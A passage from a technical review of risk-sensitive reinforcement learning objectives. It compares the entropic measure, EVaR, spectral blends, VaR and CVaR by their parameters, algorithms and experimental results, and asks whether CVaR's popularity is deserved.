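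The main difficulty with the entropic measure is choosing β, which has no natural unit. Suppose an agent estimates the measure's gradient from a batch with the bold policy's ten returns. At β = 0.01, the worst return gets 15% of the total weight, but this rises to 91% if the designer records the same rewards on a scale ten times larger. CVaR at α = 0.2 divides the weight equally between the two worst returns on either scale. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) adds that entropic estimates become noisier as risk aversion rises, though CVaR estimates also do so as the tail narrows.

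*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists the entropic measure as not coherent but EVaR as coherent. EVaR chooses β automatically:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{\beta > 0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}$$

Even if the expression has no maximum, it has a least upper bound. An algorithm can search over policies and over β in either order, as with CVaR's threshold. It solves the entropic problem for a list of β values, subtracts the second term from each result and keeps the best policy. Su and colleagues space the list so that the second term changes by a chosen error δ from one value to the next. Since the entropic measure never increases as β increases, skipping the values in between can lower the best value found by at most δ.

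At α = 0.05, starting from β = 0.01 and allowing an error of 0.1, the list has about 3,000 entries. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that nearby values should often lead to the same policy, and studies how the best policy changes over the whole range to avoid repeating work. It also considers entropic policies as approximate solutions for VaR and CVaR.

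Su and colleagues tested EVaR on a gambler who wins each bet with probability 0.68 and stops at a capital of 7. At α = 0.2 she never bets. At α = 0.4 she bets 1 unit whenever she has more than 1, so she ends with either 1 or 7. They did not compare these policies with CVaR's. In the table from Hau and colleagues, EVaR has a better 25% quantile than CVaR on three tasks, ties on three and does worse on one. The 25% quantile is a neutral criterion because it is neither EVaR nor CVaR, but the CVaR policies again come from the flawed method.

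Su and colleagues argue that EVaR is easier to interpret than the entropic measure because it closely approximates VaR and CVaR at the same level. The approximation fails when a catastrophe is much rarer than α, because EVaR can then be more than 30 times CVaR. A user can read EVaR's α as a limit on how far an adversary may distort the probabilities, but not as the share of episodes being averaged.

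### Blending several tail levels

A spectral risk measure can combine the mean with CVaR at several levels. Moghimi and Ku train agents for such blends with learned return distributions. Their method depends on an extended threshold formula. For a blend of half the mean and half CVaR at 0.2, with the threshold q fixed, the agent maximises the average of

$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}R + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(q - \frac{(q - R)_+}{0.2}\Big)$$

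Each point of return counts as 3 points below q and half a point above it. More levels add more thresholds where the slope changes.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. With h fixed, it learns the policy with the highest average h, using a state that includes the reward and the discount so far. It then reads new thresholds from the learned return distribution and updates h. If the agent solves the first step exactly, the objective never falls from one round to the next. It may still stop below the best value, as Lim and Malik's method can in the late-choice coin game. For CVaR alone, a designer can avoid this by searching over the single threshold. Moghimi and Ku consider a similar search impractical when there are many thresholds.

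The learned distributions also show how the agent's caution changes during an episode. In one example, the initial objective gives CVaR at level 0.4 a weight of 0.7 and CVaR at level 0.8 a weight of 0.3. After one step, the levels become 0.5 and 0.87 in one state and 0.25 and 0.7 in the other, so the agent is effectively more cautious in the second state.

Moghimi and Ku compared three objectives with the same algorithm on a windy version of Lunar Lander and on a simulated trading task:

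| Training objective | Lander, mean | Lander, CVaR at 0.2 | Trading, mean | Trading, CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27.4 | −8.1 | 1.43 | −1.36 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | −13.5 | 0.56 | −0.21 |
| Half of each | 31.7 | −2.9 | 1.11 | −0.68 |

In Lunar Lander, training on the blend produced a CVaR 11 points better than training on CVaR itself. Moghimi and Ku attribute this mainly to blindness to success, but the standard deviations across the five training runs were 21 points for the blend and 15 for CVaR, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trading results varied much less between runs and showed the usual trade-off, in which the blend had a higher mean but a somewhat worse CVaR.

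Blends have more parameters than CVaR, and their weights are hard to choose. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* extends training for these objectives to recorded data, but better training doesn't help a designer choose the weights.

### The four questions side by side

| Objective | Dynamic programming | Gradient from episodes | Rare extremes | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
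| CVaR | Needs the remaining threshold | Simple, but uses only the tail | Multiplies probability by at most 1/α | Share of worst episodes |
| Mean minus variance | Hard in general | Needs two batches | Penalty grows with the square of the deviation, including for gains | Depends on reward units |
| Mean minus Gini deviation | As for spectral measures if λ ≤ 1 | Simple, uses nearly all episodes | Multiplies probability by at most 1 + λ | Price of spread, independent of units |
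| VaR | Needs a risk level | Simple direction, but uses only the tail | Ignores severity beyond the cutoff | Chance of a worse result |
| Entropic measure | Original state, plus time if discounted | Simple, but the worst episodes dominate | Weight grows exponentially with severity | Depends on reward units |
| EVaR | As for the entropic measure, at many values of β | As for the entropic measure, at the best β | Multiplier can far exceed 1/α | Tail level, but not a tail average |
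| Spectral measures | Need the reward and discount so far, and a search over thresholds | Weighted sum of CVaR gradients | Depends on the weight at the worst quantile | Several levels and weights |

### A good compromise or a habit

CVaR may lead because it is the best compromise. It accounts for the size of losses in the tail, which VaR does not. Unlike variance, it never penalises a gain, and its parameter keeps the same meaning if the designer changes the units of reward. Familiarity alone would have favoured exponential objectives and policy gradients for variance, which both came before the CVaR policy gradient. Luo and Delage's recent method keeps CVaR as the goal and uses VaR only to make training easier.

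The case for CVaR is weaker against EVaR and spectral blends. Hau and colleagues (2023) link the spread of VaR and CVaR in reinforcement learning to high-stakes applications, and support CVaR by citing its coherence and its role in banking regulation. But EVaR and spectral measures are also coherent, and the diversification argument for coherence does not apply to an agent that randomises between actions. Banking regulation also does not rely on CVaR alone. The Basel Committee kept VaR for credit valuation adjustment, which covers the risk that a trading partner's credit will worsen, because VaR is easier to check against actual results.

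Some researchers also appear to cite coherence without relying on it. Su and colleagues mark VaR as coherent in a table, and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* makes the same mistake. Neither paper's results depend on the error.

Shared benchmarks may reinforce the habit of defaulting to CVaR. Greenberg and colleagues built the Guarded Maze to test CVaR, and Luo, Liu and colleagues adapted it for Gini deviation. Later CVaR studies reused the maze, along with versions of Lunar Lander that add random rewards on one side. In many of these tasks the noise is symmetric and the agent can avoid it, so several objectives favour the same policy and the tasks can't be used to show that CVaR was the wrong objective.

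CVaR's advantages therefore explain its lead over variance, VaR and the entropic measure better than its lead over EVaR and spectral blends. EVaR has drawbacks, including infinite values for some heavy-tailed losses, but researchers have rarely tested it against a sound CVaR method. A fair test would use tasks where the objectives favour different policies, and score every policy by every measure. Moghimi and Ku's trading experiment comes closest, but its seven measures are all spectral, so it leaves out VaR, EVaR and variance.
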